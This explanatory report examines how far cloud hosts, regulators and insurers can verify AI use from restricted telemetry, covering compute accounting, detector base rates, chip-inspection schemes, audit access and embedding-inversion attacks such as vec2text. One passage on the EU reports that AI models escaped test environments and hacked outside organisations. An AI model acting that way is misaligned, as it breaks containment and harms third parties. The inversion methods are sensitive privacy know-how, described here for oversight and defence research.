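# How much third parties can verify about AI use from restricted telemetry alone

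## What outsiders can see of AI use, and what counts as verifying it

Telemetry is the measurements and records that computer systems produce while they run, such as how long a customer rented a machine, how much power it drew and the size of each data packet it sent. The third parties who oversee artificial intelligence, who are neither the user nor the developer of the model, are in practice mostly cloud providers, insurers and regulators. They often have to work from restricted telemetry, which leaves out users' prompts, the model's outputs and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). How much they can establish from the remaining data depends a good deal on the question they are trying to answer.

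In an ordinary arrangement, a company building an assistant for its staff rents GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) from a cloud host and trains a small model on them. For harder questions, the assistant calls a larger model, run by another firm, over an encrypted connection. The company also turns its internal documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of a piece of text, and keeps them in a hosted database so that the assistant can find relevant passages. By default, the outside parties would see roughly the following.

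| Party | What it sees by default | What stays out of its view |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses; the hardware rented and the hours used; power draw and traffic between machines; sometimes how busy each chip is | The company's code, training data and model |
| Network operator | The addresses at each end of the connection; the size, timing and direction of packets | The text inside the packets |
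| Model provider | Account and payment details; the number and timing of calls; prompts and outputs while its servers process them | The work on the rented GPUs; what staff do with the answers |
| Database host | The embeddings; the number and timing of look-ups; any text the company stores beside them | Documents the company keeps elsewhere |
| Insurer | The application form, supporting documents, past claims | Anything live |
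| Regulator | Filings the law requires, complaints, incident reports | Anything live |

The first row is well documented. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compiled it from the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and from conversations with them. They found that hosts already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. The other rows follow from how the services work, and contracts can change them. For example, a model provider that promises zero data retention agrees not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request, so a week later it holds little more than account details and call counts.

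Nobody in the table sees all of the company's AI use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, the main limit of cloud records is that each provider's records cover only its own cloud and miss machines on a company's own premises. If the company splits its training between two clouds, each provider has an accurate record of only its share of the job.

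### The kinds of restricted telemetry

The types of data in the table reveal different things. Embeddings look like noise to a human reader, which gives the original text some protection, but embedding inversion, which reconstructs text from its embedding, can undo part of it. Encryption hides the contents of packets but not their sizes, timings and directions, and traffic analysis tries to infer from these what the communication is about. Hardware readings include power draw, memory traffic and how heavily a chip is being used. An overseer can use them for workload classification, which means deciding whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing something else.

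Customer identities are names, payment details and, where someone has checked, the people who ultimately own the customer. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to establish these before or while it serves the customer. Account records show when an account opened, how many calls it made, at what hours and to which model, but not the content of those calls. A narrow safety signal is the result from a detector that scans the content and passes on only that result, such as a flag that some prompt tripped a filter for weapons questions, without the prompt itself.

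With any of these, an overseer can know what a record contains without knowing what can be reliably concluded from it when real cases are rare, or whether the information in it is truthful. The cloud host reads the power meter itself, but the customer supplies the billing address, and an insurer's file may consist almost entirely of the applicant's own answers.

### When a regulator can demand more

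Some regulators can go well beyond the last row of the table. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, the first and milder step is to require a provider to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If that information is insufficient, or if the concern is a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model. To do so, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to its *Article 92* page.

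The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go further. Access may extend to the weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspecting and changing the system's state during an interaction, and it may include everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, which matters if a provider might tune its behaviour to the test. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines run to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

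So far the Commission has publicly used only its milder powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission had sent requests for information to the two AI developers, whose models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, and that it might open formal proceedings within weeks.

These powers bind model providers, so they don't reach the company in the example, which only calls somebody else's general-purpose model. Full access to a model also shows little about how one customer used it in the past. A request for "any additional information" might cover usage records if a provider's compliance depended on them, but the evaluation power concerns the model. The example still matters for what counts as feasible, because an overseer who can demand access needs less from telemetry. *Mechanisms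 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the general point that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often stand in for technical methods that don't exist yet.

### Four claims of rising difficulty

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party "greater confidence" that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. By that definition, verification is a matter of degree, and whether telemetry can verify AI use depends on which claim about the use is being checked and how sure the verifier needs to be. It helps to distinguish four claims.

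The easiest claim to verify in ordinary conditions is who the customer is. The second is how much computing the customer used. A customer with 64 GPUs for 30 days had 46,080 GPU-hours, so no training run on those GPUs in that time can have used more. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and point out that the total is an upper bound on any single job, even when the host doesn't know what the job was. The third claim is whether the work was training a model, running one, or something unrelated such as graphics. The fourth is whether the work was misuse, meaning a person used the system for harmful or forbidden ends, or misbehaviour, meaning the AI system itself acted against the instructions or interests of the people responsible for it.

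Heim and colleagues rate the first three as feasible or likely feasible for very large customers, using data the hosts mostly have. They also consider "detailed workload verification", such as checking what sort of data went into a training run. They judge this impossible at present without seeing the customer's code or data directly, though confidential computing (secure hardware that can prove things about a job without exposing it) might change that.

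Even that does not establish the fourth claim. If a host could prove that a customer trained a model on viral gene sequences, the customer might still be a vaccine developer, and power readings reveal little about purpose. Misbehaviour is hard to verify for a similar reason. An AI agent that deletes a thousand files may be out of control, or it may have been told to clear the disk.

The order of the first two claims is less secure than it looks. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of their identity information, but would find it highly difficult or impossible to alter the billing record of hardware and hours. An honest customer is easy to identify, but when someone works through a shell company, the host may know to the hour how much computing it sold without knowing who bought it. KYC rules are also weakened because a customer whom one provider turns away can spread the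 work over several providers or jurisdictions, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### What an alarm is worth when real cases are rare

An overseer who wants to make the third or fourth claim will usually rely on a detector, and a few quantities decide what its alarms are worth. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that really are of the kind sought. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, follows from the other three:

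precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of everything screened that is a real case and raises an alarm. The bottom line adds the share that is innocent but still raises an alarm.

Suppose a provider screens a million customers, of whom 100, or one in 10,000, are doing something forbidden. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which most people would describe as 99% accurate, flags 99 of those 100 and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent customers. Its precision is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%, so about 99 of every 100 accusations would be false.

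The result depends far more on the base rate than on the detector. Here is the same detector applied to different populations:

| Share of cases that are real | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the base-rate fallacy with an example close to the second line. With 100 innocent cases for each attack, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

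Better recall hardly improves precision. At a base rate of one case in 10,000, even perfect recall would leave precision at 1%. The false-positive rate has to fall to about the base rate before even half the alarms are real. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the detector could flag only about one innocent customer in 91,000.

The other option is to screen fewer customers. Heim and colleagues propose looking only at those with enough hardware for frontier-scale work, which excludes the vast majority. If all 100 bad customers in the example were among the 10,000 largest, the base rate in that group would be 1%, and half of the same detector's flags would be correct. However, this approach would miss anyone who keeps each account below the size limit.

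A detector that raises no false alarms in n innocent test cases may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 innocent cases with no false alarms, the rate could still be 1%, as it is for the detector in the worked example. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 innocent cases without a false alarm. These cases must also be independent of one another and resemble the customers the detector will be used on.

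The same rule applies to misses. A detector that caught all 30 known cases of some misuse could still miss one in ten cases, and confirmed cases of serious misuse are usually scarce.

### Why laboratory results flatter a detector

In a closed-world test, every case belongs to one of the classes the detector was trained on. The clearest evidence of how this affects results comes from website fingerprinting, a form of traffic analysis that long predates AI chatbots. The attacker uses the timing and direction of packets to try to recognise which site someone is visiting through Tor, a network that hides this by passing encrypted traffic through volunteer relays.

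If every visit in a test goes to one of 95 known sites, the detector can confuse one site with another, but it can't mistake a visit to an unlisted site for a visit to a listed one, which is the error that ruins precision in the real world. An open-world test adds visits to unlisted sites, but this solves the problem only if those visits resemble what people do. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) surveyed 28 datasets and found that researchers had nearly always generated the visits with automated browsers. Most datasets concentrated on popular pages, and none reflected how often people really visit each site. Jansen and colleagues also recorded nearly 14 million genuine connections, which went to over 1.1 million domains, 80% of which appeared exactly once.

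Detectors also pick up on accidental patterns in how their data was assembled. Arp and colleagues trained a well-known Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96% of the malware, but only 85% when both kinds of app came from Google's store. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

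Detectors can also become less reliable when the network changes or time passes. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) compared five fingerprinting detectors, all of which did well on a standard laboratory dataset. When they were trained on traffic from a computer in Australia and tested on traffic from one in Canada, recall for two of them fell from 96% to 3% and from 93% to under 1%. Both relied heavily on timing, which differs between networks. After six months, recall for the detector that held up best had fallen from 96% to 67%.

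Laboratory results still have value, but researchers who study Tor disagree about how much to discount them. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, concluded that real-world attacks were likely infeasible for more than a small set of sites. Shadbeh and colleagues reply that the earlier study put its attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker had to learn from traffic labelled only by domain, even though pages within a domain look quite different. Without that limitation, their best detector reached 96% precision and 92% recall against a background of real Tor traffic, even across the two networks.

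That strong result holds at ten innocent visits for each real one. To account for base rates, their field uses a version of the precision formula from *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) that explicitly includes the ratio of innocent to real cases. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about a third of one percent. At one real visit in 10,000, the same detector at the same setting would have a precision of about 3%. A stricter threshold would raise precision but miss more real visits. Both camps could therefore be right if they are assuming different base rates.

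### Opening an inquiry and proving a case

Whether a detector with 1% precision is useful depends on what happens after it flags a customer. In the worked example, the detector flagged about 10,000 of a million customers, including 99 of the 100 bad ones, so a flagged customer was about a hundred times more likely to be a real case than one picked at random. If each flag leads only to a short query about what the customer is doing, a hundred queries for each real case may be acceptable. But closing accounts, refusing claims or reporting customers to the authorities on the same evidence would seriously harm thousands of innocent customers. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that even a 5% error rate may be too high for classifiers of computing jobs in production, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

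In their own scheme, an alarm starts an inquiry. The host verifies the customer's identity, asks the customer to declare what the hardware is for, checks that declaration with an automated classifier, and follows up if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. They compare this to selective tax audits and to banks asking a client to explain an odd transaction.

A second check can greatly improve precision if it's independent of the first. Running another test with the same error rates on the 10,098 flagged customers would leave about 98 real cases and 100 innocent customers flagged, raising precision from 1% to nearly 50%. But two detectors reading the same power meter tend to be wrong about the same customers, so the second would add much less.

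An inquiry also requires a way to get more evidence. A tax inspector can ask for receipts, and the European Commission can move from requesting information to evaluating the model. A network operator that sees a suspicious pattern of packets has no such next step, and neither does a host whose contract forbids it to look inside the customer's job. They can ask the customer, but if the answer is a plausible lie, the telemetry that raised the suspicion may not help them expose it.

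## Four views on how much restricted telemetry can prove

The literature contains four broad positions on how much an overseer can learn from restricted telemetry. Researchers in compute governance, which regulates AI through the hardware it runs on, argue that coarse facts about customers and computing are enough for the most important rules. Privacy and security researchers, joined by civil-liberties groups, reply that such records reveal much more than their defenders admit. Specialists in auditing AI argue that judging whether a system or its use is harmful takes much closer access. Others would replace outside inference with trusted software or hardware that checks the content where it is processed and reports only the result. Several authors hold more than one of these positions.

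### Coarse facts may be all the rules need

Heim and colleagues start from a weakness in current regulation. Governments learn what AI companies are doing mostly from the companies themselves. Compute providers, the cloud hosts and other firms that run AI data centres, have their own records. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few providers can supply, so a regulator could check on many developers through a handful of firms.

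Heim and colleagues give these providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they note who rented which hardware and for how long, so that investigators can trace responsibility after an accident. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and compare what customers say they are doing with how they use the machines. In some cases they are also enforcers and cut off customers that break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments. For example, an airline checks passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board.

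Coarse records are better for showing that a customer followed a rule than for showing that it broke one. Suppose developers must notify the government before any training run above a certain number of operations, and a customer who has given no notice says it is only training several small models. The provider can multiply the top speed of the customer's chips by the hours rented to get the most operations the customer could have run. If that total is below the threshold, no run on those machines can have broken the rule, and nobody has to look at the customer's code. If it is above, the customer may or may not have broken the rule, and the provider has to check hardware readings, such as whether all the machines are exchanging data as they would in one large run.

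The approach also fits how governments have written rules. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a quantity providers can estimate from billing data.

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a run between providers. Heim and colleagues answer that each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to spread a next-generation run over more than ten providers and would struggle to find that many with enough chips. This answer depends on the tenfold pattern continuing. A developer could also still split a run slightly over the threshold between two providers, although the resulting model would presumably be only slightly more capable than those the rule already permits.

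In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes a harder opponent, a company or government that will break a rule on training whenever it expects to get away with it. Shavit models the proposal on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, but inspectors have found ways to check which a country is doing.

In Shavit's scheme, built-in software on each AI chip would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would record the copy's hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. When an inspector later finds a hash on a chip, the owner must show which run it came from, and the inspector's side checks this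 by repeating short stretches of that run. The scheme works only if faking a matching transcript is very hard, which Shavit leaves as an open problem.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a share q of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those chips recorded a hash from it with probability r, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss the run is (1 − qr)ˢ. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, which makes r about 95% over a month. If 1% of the chips took part, inspecting about 240 chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. If 10% took part, inspecting 24 gives the same chance.

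The chance of finding a training run depends on the share of chips it uses, so a run of fixed size gets harder to find as the total stock grows. Shavit estimates that in a world with ten million advanced chips, about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

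Shavit acknowledges a large gap in the scheme. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there's no straightforward way to detect on the chip whether it is training a neural network. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips their owners agreed to have monitored. The scheme also doesn't cover what people do with a finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on ordinary graphics cards, and Shavit thinks policing people's own computers to prevent this would be unethical.

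*Beyond Training* (2026) extends the case for coarse records from training to everyday use. One monitoring method it describes records, for each call to a model, the number of tokens (fragments of text) that went in, came out and, for some models, were used in reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already produce such counts. They measure the amount of use precisely, but a 2,000-token chemistry lesson and 2,000 tokens of instructions for making a nerve agent produce the same record.

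Interest in this kind of monitoring extends well beyond compute-governance specialists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes access to cloud computing and hardware as an important way to see who is using computing power, for what and where. It also lists key challenges in tracking how people use AI, including protecting their privacy, building infrastructure for sharing findings, and developing tools to draw useful conclusions from usage data about AI's effects.

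### Records without text can still be surveillance

Heim and colleagues describe the data that providers would rely on as "non-confidential information". Privacy and security researchers doubt that records deserve this label just because they contain no readable text. An embedding is useful for searching documents only because it preserves their meaning, so whoever holds the embeddings has some of the documents' content. The size and timing of an encrypted message can also depend on its content, which makes website fingerprinting possible. If these researchers are right, a rule that lets an overseer collect everything except prompts and outputs does little to protect confidentiality, and the collection should face the same legal limits as reading the text.

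On the compute-governance side, Heim and colleagues concede part of this. They note that some readings from individual machines could expose details of the customer's data, but they don't propose examining the data itself.

Identity records can intrude on privacy even without sophisticated analysis, because a list of the internet addresses someone logged in from, with dates and times, roughly shows where that person was and when. The civil-liberties case against collecting such records took shape in 2024, when the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud providers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but objected to much of the method. CDT (2024) explained in its comments to the department that providers would have to keep the name, address, payment details, phone number and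 log-in history of every foreign customer, however small the risk, for two years after the account closed or was last used.

Americans would be affected too. Providers would have to establish which customers were US persons, broadly citizens and permanent residents, and few documents other than a passport or green card prove that. CDT expected many providers to keep copies of these documents, including those of journalists and dissidents, in case of an audit. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) adds that both governments and hackers would seek these collections. The group, a coalition of technology companies, human-rights organisations, academics and investors, feared that the rules would harm civil-society organisations and marginalised people around the world.

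Both organisations also objected on legal grounds to the proposal's requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain customer records from such companies, and they argued that a standing duty to report would bypass that step. CDT further objected that the duty covered models whose "potential capabilities" could help with malicious cyber activity, which could include almost any large model. It suggested that providers destroy copies of identity documents soon after checking them, keep less data for less time, and hand over records only through existing legal procedures.

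Foreign governments may object. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected European resentment of American surveillance to affect the response, and noted that French experts had already raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report to their own governments, which could then share selected information with one another.

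These objections apply more to the Commerce Department's proposal than to the scheme of Heim and colleagues, who explicitly decline to defend identity checks on all foreign customers. Their scheme concerns the few companies able to train frontier models, and they point out that European privacy law protects individuals much more strongly than companies. That defence weakens as monitoring moves from training to use, because a log of every call to a chatbot describes ordinary people.

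### The same computation can serve good and bad ends

Shavit sees "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime. The two need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Critics of telemetry conclude from this that an overseer has to see the content, know the context or examine the model to identify misuse.

There is a similar problem with usage patterns. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) examines capability gains that come from outside the model, such as from using more computing power on each answer. A cloud provider could in principle look for misuse by watching for unusually heavy use, but the paper expresses doubt that dangerous uses will need enough extra computing to stand out, or that they will keep needing it. Someone running a model for days to find software flaws to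 exploit may look just like a security team trying to fix them.

Allison and Triolo point out that cloud companies would probably have to rely on customers' own accounts of their safety testing and past security breaches. They also find it unclear whether the data would be enough for officials to judge the risks and decide how to respond.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed argument for closer access. It distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access provides information about the model, such as its training data, documentation, the developer's own test results and details of how it is used.

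They argue that black-box testing can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can pose the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal, then compare the answers. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's internal state represents the user's politics. If it doesn't, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model won't pander to the user's political views. Auditors who can train the model further can also bring out harmful abilities that its developer suppressed but didn't remove, and those who can see its training data can trace a fault to its source.

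Other researchers put more value on black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it produces concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Both views still require an auditor to at least be able to question the system and read its answers, which restricted telemetry doesn't allow.

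This literature applies only partly to AI use. An audit investigates what a model can do, while usage records describe what somebody did, and even full access to the weights won't reveal what a particular customer asked. For misuse, the nearest equivalent of white-box access is access to the conversation itself, and the nearest equivalent of outside-the-box access is knowing who the customer is and what the work is for. Casper and colleagues' warning that weak audits can do harm by creating unearned trust does apply directly, because certifying that a company's computing patterns look normal could have the same effect.

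### Checking at the source

Another group of proposals is meant to provide both privacy and proof. A detector or device that already has access to the content runs the check, and the overseer receives only the result.

In the software version, the model provider runs a program that scans conversations. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes an automated system that would keep and inspect particular logs only when a high-precision detector flagged a specific kind of misuse. No one would read the other conversations. The paper still questions whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal and commercially viable.

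The hardware version usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The processor can sign a statement about the code it is running. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use this to prove they had run a particular safety test or had not trained on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated these techniques in production.

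Shavit's scheme ends with a similar step. At first, the owner gives the inspector only hashes of the training transcripts. The transcripts themselves later go into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the transcripts match the hashes, repeats parts of the training, checks the run against the rules and reports whether it passed. The inspector can then learn things that billing records cannot show, such as whether the training data included code for exploiting software flaws.

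Casper and colleagues propose a version of this idea for audits. Outside auditors could run white-box tests on a model through special interfaces that prevent them from copying its weights, or in secure rooms on the developer's premises.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to reduce the need to infer what chips are computing. Training a model across many chips involves moving huge amounts of data between them, whereas a chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore cap the bandwidth between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. They would then have to check the cables and the cap, but not what the chips were computing.

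All of these methods can measure only what someone chose in advance. A detector built to find questions about weapons, for example, can't be used to measure fraud. A signature can prove that a certain program examined a conversation and flagged it, but if 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, signing them doesn't change that error rate.

### Which views are compatible

Compute-governance and auditing researchers mostly answer different questions. Heim and colleagues want to know who is running large training jobs, while Casper and colleagues want enough access to judge whether a model is safe. A regulator could use billing records to find out which companies are training large models, then send those companies auditors with white-box access. Shavit's proposal includes both kinds of check, starting with a count of chips and ending with an inspection of the training data.

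The same telemetry record can reveal too much and prove too little, and the worst case for the public is a record that exposes people without establishing anything about them. Suppose an eavesdropper guesses that certain people are asking a chatbot about cancer, and is right six times in ten. That is a serious invasion of privacy, but an insurer that refused claims based on those guesses would be wrong four times in ten. Even the exact text may not show why someone wrote it, because a question about how a toxin works could come from a poisoner or a pharmacology student.

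Compute-governance researchers and civil-liberties groups disagree about whether providers should collect records by default. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records before anyone suspects a particular customer, partly so that investigators can use them after an incident. CDT wants providers to hold as little data as possible and to hand it over only when the government has followed proper legal process. Checking at the source would ease this conflict if it worked, since the overseer would receive less data, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to any machine scanning of private conversations.

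### The points in dispute

One disagreement is about how much content restricted telemetry carries, which depends on the kind of data. A month's electricity total and an embedding of a medical letter both count as restricted telemetry, but only the embedding was made to represent a text's meaning. The relevant measure for each kind is how much of the original content an outsider with realistic means could recover.

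The parties also disagree about whether detection would work in rare cases and against hostile operators. Screening only the largest customers doesn't help with misuse by people whose accounts look ordinary. Heim and colleagues hope that disguising a run costing tens of millions of dollars would waste too much computing to be attractive. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic because they have states in mind, which may be willing to pay for the extra computing. They expect it would be difficult to classify a state's work from readings like power draw, though perhaps feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code to collect correctly labelled examples.

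Another dispute is whether providers can establish their customers' identities. Heim and colleagues think providers can do this for a few very large customers if they borrow methods that banks use for high-risk clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. They also warn that AI is making it easier to fake documents convincingly. For ordinary customers, more reliable checks generally mean collecting more sensitive documents, so the measures that would make KYC more useful to an overseer are often the ones civil-liberties groups dislike most.

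A provider's records are a useful check on a developer because the provider is a separate company. But some developers run their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their cloud host. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms would have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and direct inspection. Signed readings from the chips would help, but Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors in Shavit's scheme also physically examine it for signs of tampering.

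## What embeddings give away about the text behind them

Embeddings come closer to the text itself than any other kind of restricted telemetry. An embedding is a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that a model called an encoder produces from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can search by embedding a question and finding the stored embeddings nearest to it. Companies that use a hosted database for this often send it only the embeddings and keep the documents. The host can still often recover a short text word for word, and the subject of a longer one, if it knows the encoder and the customer hasn't altered the numbers.

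### How vec2text inverts an embedding

The best-known inversion method, vec2text, comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Suppose a host holds the embedding of an unknown sentence and can send texts of its own to the same encoder. It could in principle embed every possible sentence until one produced the same numbers, but there are far too many. Vec2text starts from an informed guess and improves it:

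1. A language model that has learned from millions of passages and their embeddings writes a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder turns that guess into an embedding.
3. A second language model takes the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version.
4. The cycle repeats, up to 50 times. In a wider search, the program keeps several candidate texts in each round and carries forward those whose embeddings lie closest to the target.

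Most of the success comes from the corrections. With GTR-base, an openly available encoder, the first guess was almost never exactly right on 32-token Wikipedia passages, which are about 25 words each. Twenty rounds of correction recovered 40% of the passages exactly, and 50 rounds with the wider search recovered 92%. For an OpenAI encoder of the time, exact recovery was 61% at 32 tokens and 8% at around 81 tokens, although most of the individual words in the longer texts were still correct.

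Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2text on hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted invented patient names. It recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. Even small mistakes could matter. In one note, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson".

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the attack with the original trained models and recovered 94% of the 32-token passages, compared with 92% originally. They also found that the attack was less reliable under other conditions. An inverter trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered under 5% of 32-token passages exactly, and results on unfamiliar kinds of text were often well below those first published. Yet the same inverter recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, so embeddings can preserve the spelling of text that has little meaning.

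### Results for current commercial encoders

Those encoders are now several years old. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) retrained vec2text against two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR-base for comparison. It tested 800 texts in each of five categories, each text 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a typed question. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

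| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many of the failures seem to have kept much of the meaning. On BERTScore, which measures the contextual similarity of two texts, every category of prose scored above 87 out of 100 for every encoder, while code scored between 47 and 68.

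Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge the limits of this result. They used one attack, one training run for each encoder and only short English texts, and they didn't measure whether the attack recovered names or numbers correctly. The health-related texts are prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to guess. They also didn't run the attack with shuffled or missing embeddings, which would have shown how much of its success came from what the language model had already learned about the questions people usually ask.

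However, the exact-match rates probably understate what a determined attacker could recover. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and left out the wider search, and they recovered at most 15% of the texts exactly from embeddings made by GTR-base, the encoder used in the 92% result. Their inverters had also trained on passages that could be much longer than the test texts, and a mismatch in length badly hurt the attack in the reproducibility study. Training inverters for all three encoders took roughly 770 GPU-hours, which is well within the means of a database company.

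### What an inverter must know about the encoder

Vec2text needs a large set of texts paired with their embeddings for training, and it needs to embed each new guess. Anyone can buy these embeddings if the customer uses a known commercial encoder. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million passages cost about $35 at 2023 prices. A host that doesn't know the encoder has a harder task, because different encoders generally turn the same sentence into lists of numbers that can't be compared directly.

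Sometimes an outsider can work out which encoder a system uses. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) send test questions to a document-search system, note which documents come back, and run the same questions through a list of candidate encoders. They rule out any candidate that returns a different set of documents. The method works only if the outsider can query the system, has access to the same documents and has the right encoder on the list.

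Other methods translate embeddings from an unfamiliar encoder into those a familiar one would have produced. *ALGEN* (2025) learns that translation from a few leaked texts whose embeddings the attacker also has. It reports that with a single leaked example, the recovered text scored 10 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap. With 1,000 examples, the score was about 46 for one open encoder and over 41 for two of OpenAI's.

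*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs no such examples. It works because encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns, so two passages that are close together under one encoder are usually close together under another. The attacker embeds a separate collection of texts with a known encoder, then trains a translator between those embeddings and the leaked ones. Training pushes the translator towards output that a second network can't distinguish from the known encoder's real embeddings. It also penalises the translator if translating an embedding there and back changes it, or if translation changes how similar the embeddings are to each other.

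When the test and training texts came from the same source, more than 90% of translated embeddings in 18 of 20 encoder pairings were closer to their correct counterparts than to any of about 8,000 others. On hospital records, the rate was 60% or lower in 18 pairings and as low as 1% in two. Jha and colleagues also ran a general-purpose inverter on translated embeddings of 50 corporate emails. For some encoder pairs, an AI judge decided that the output revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails. But the reconstructions were loose. One email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec".

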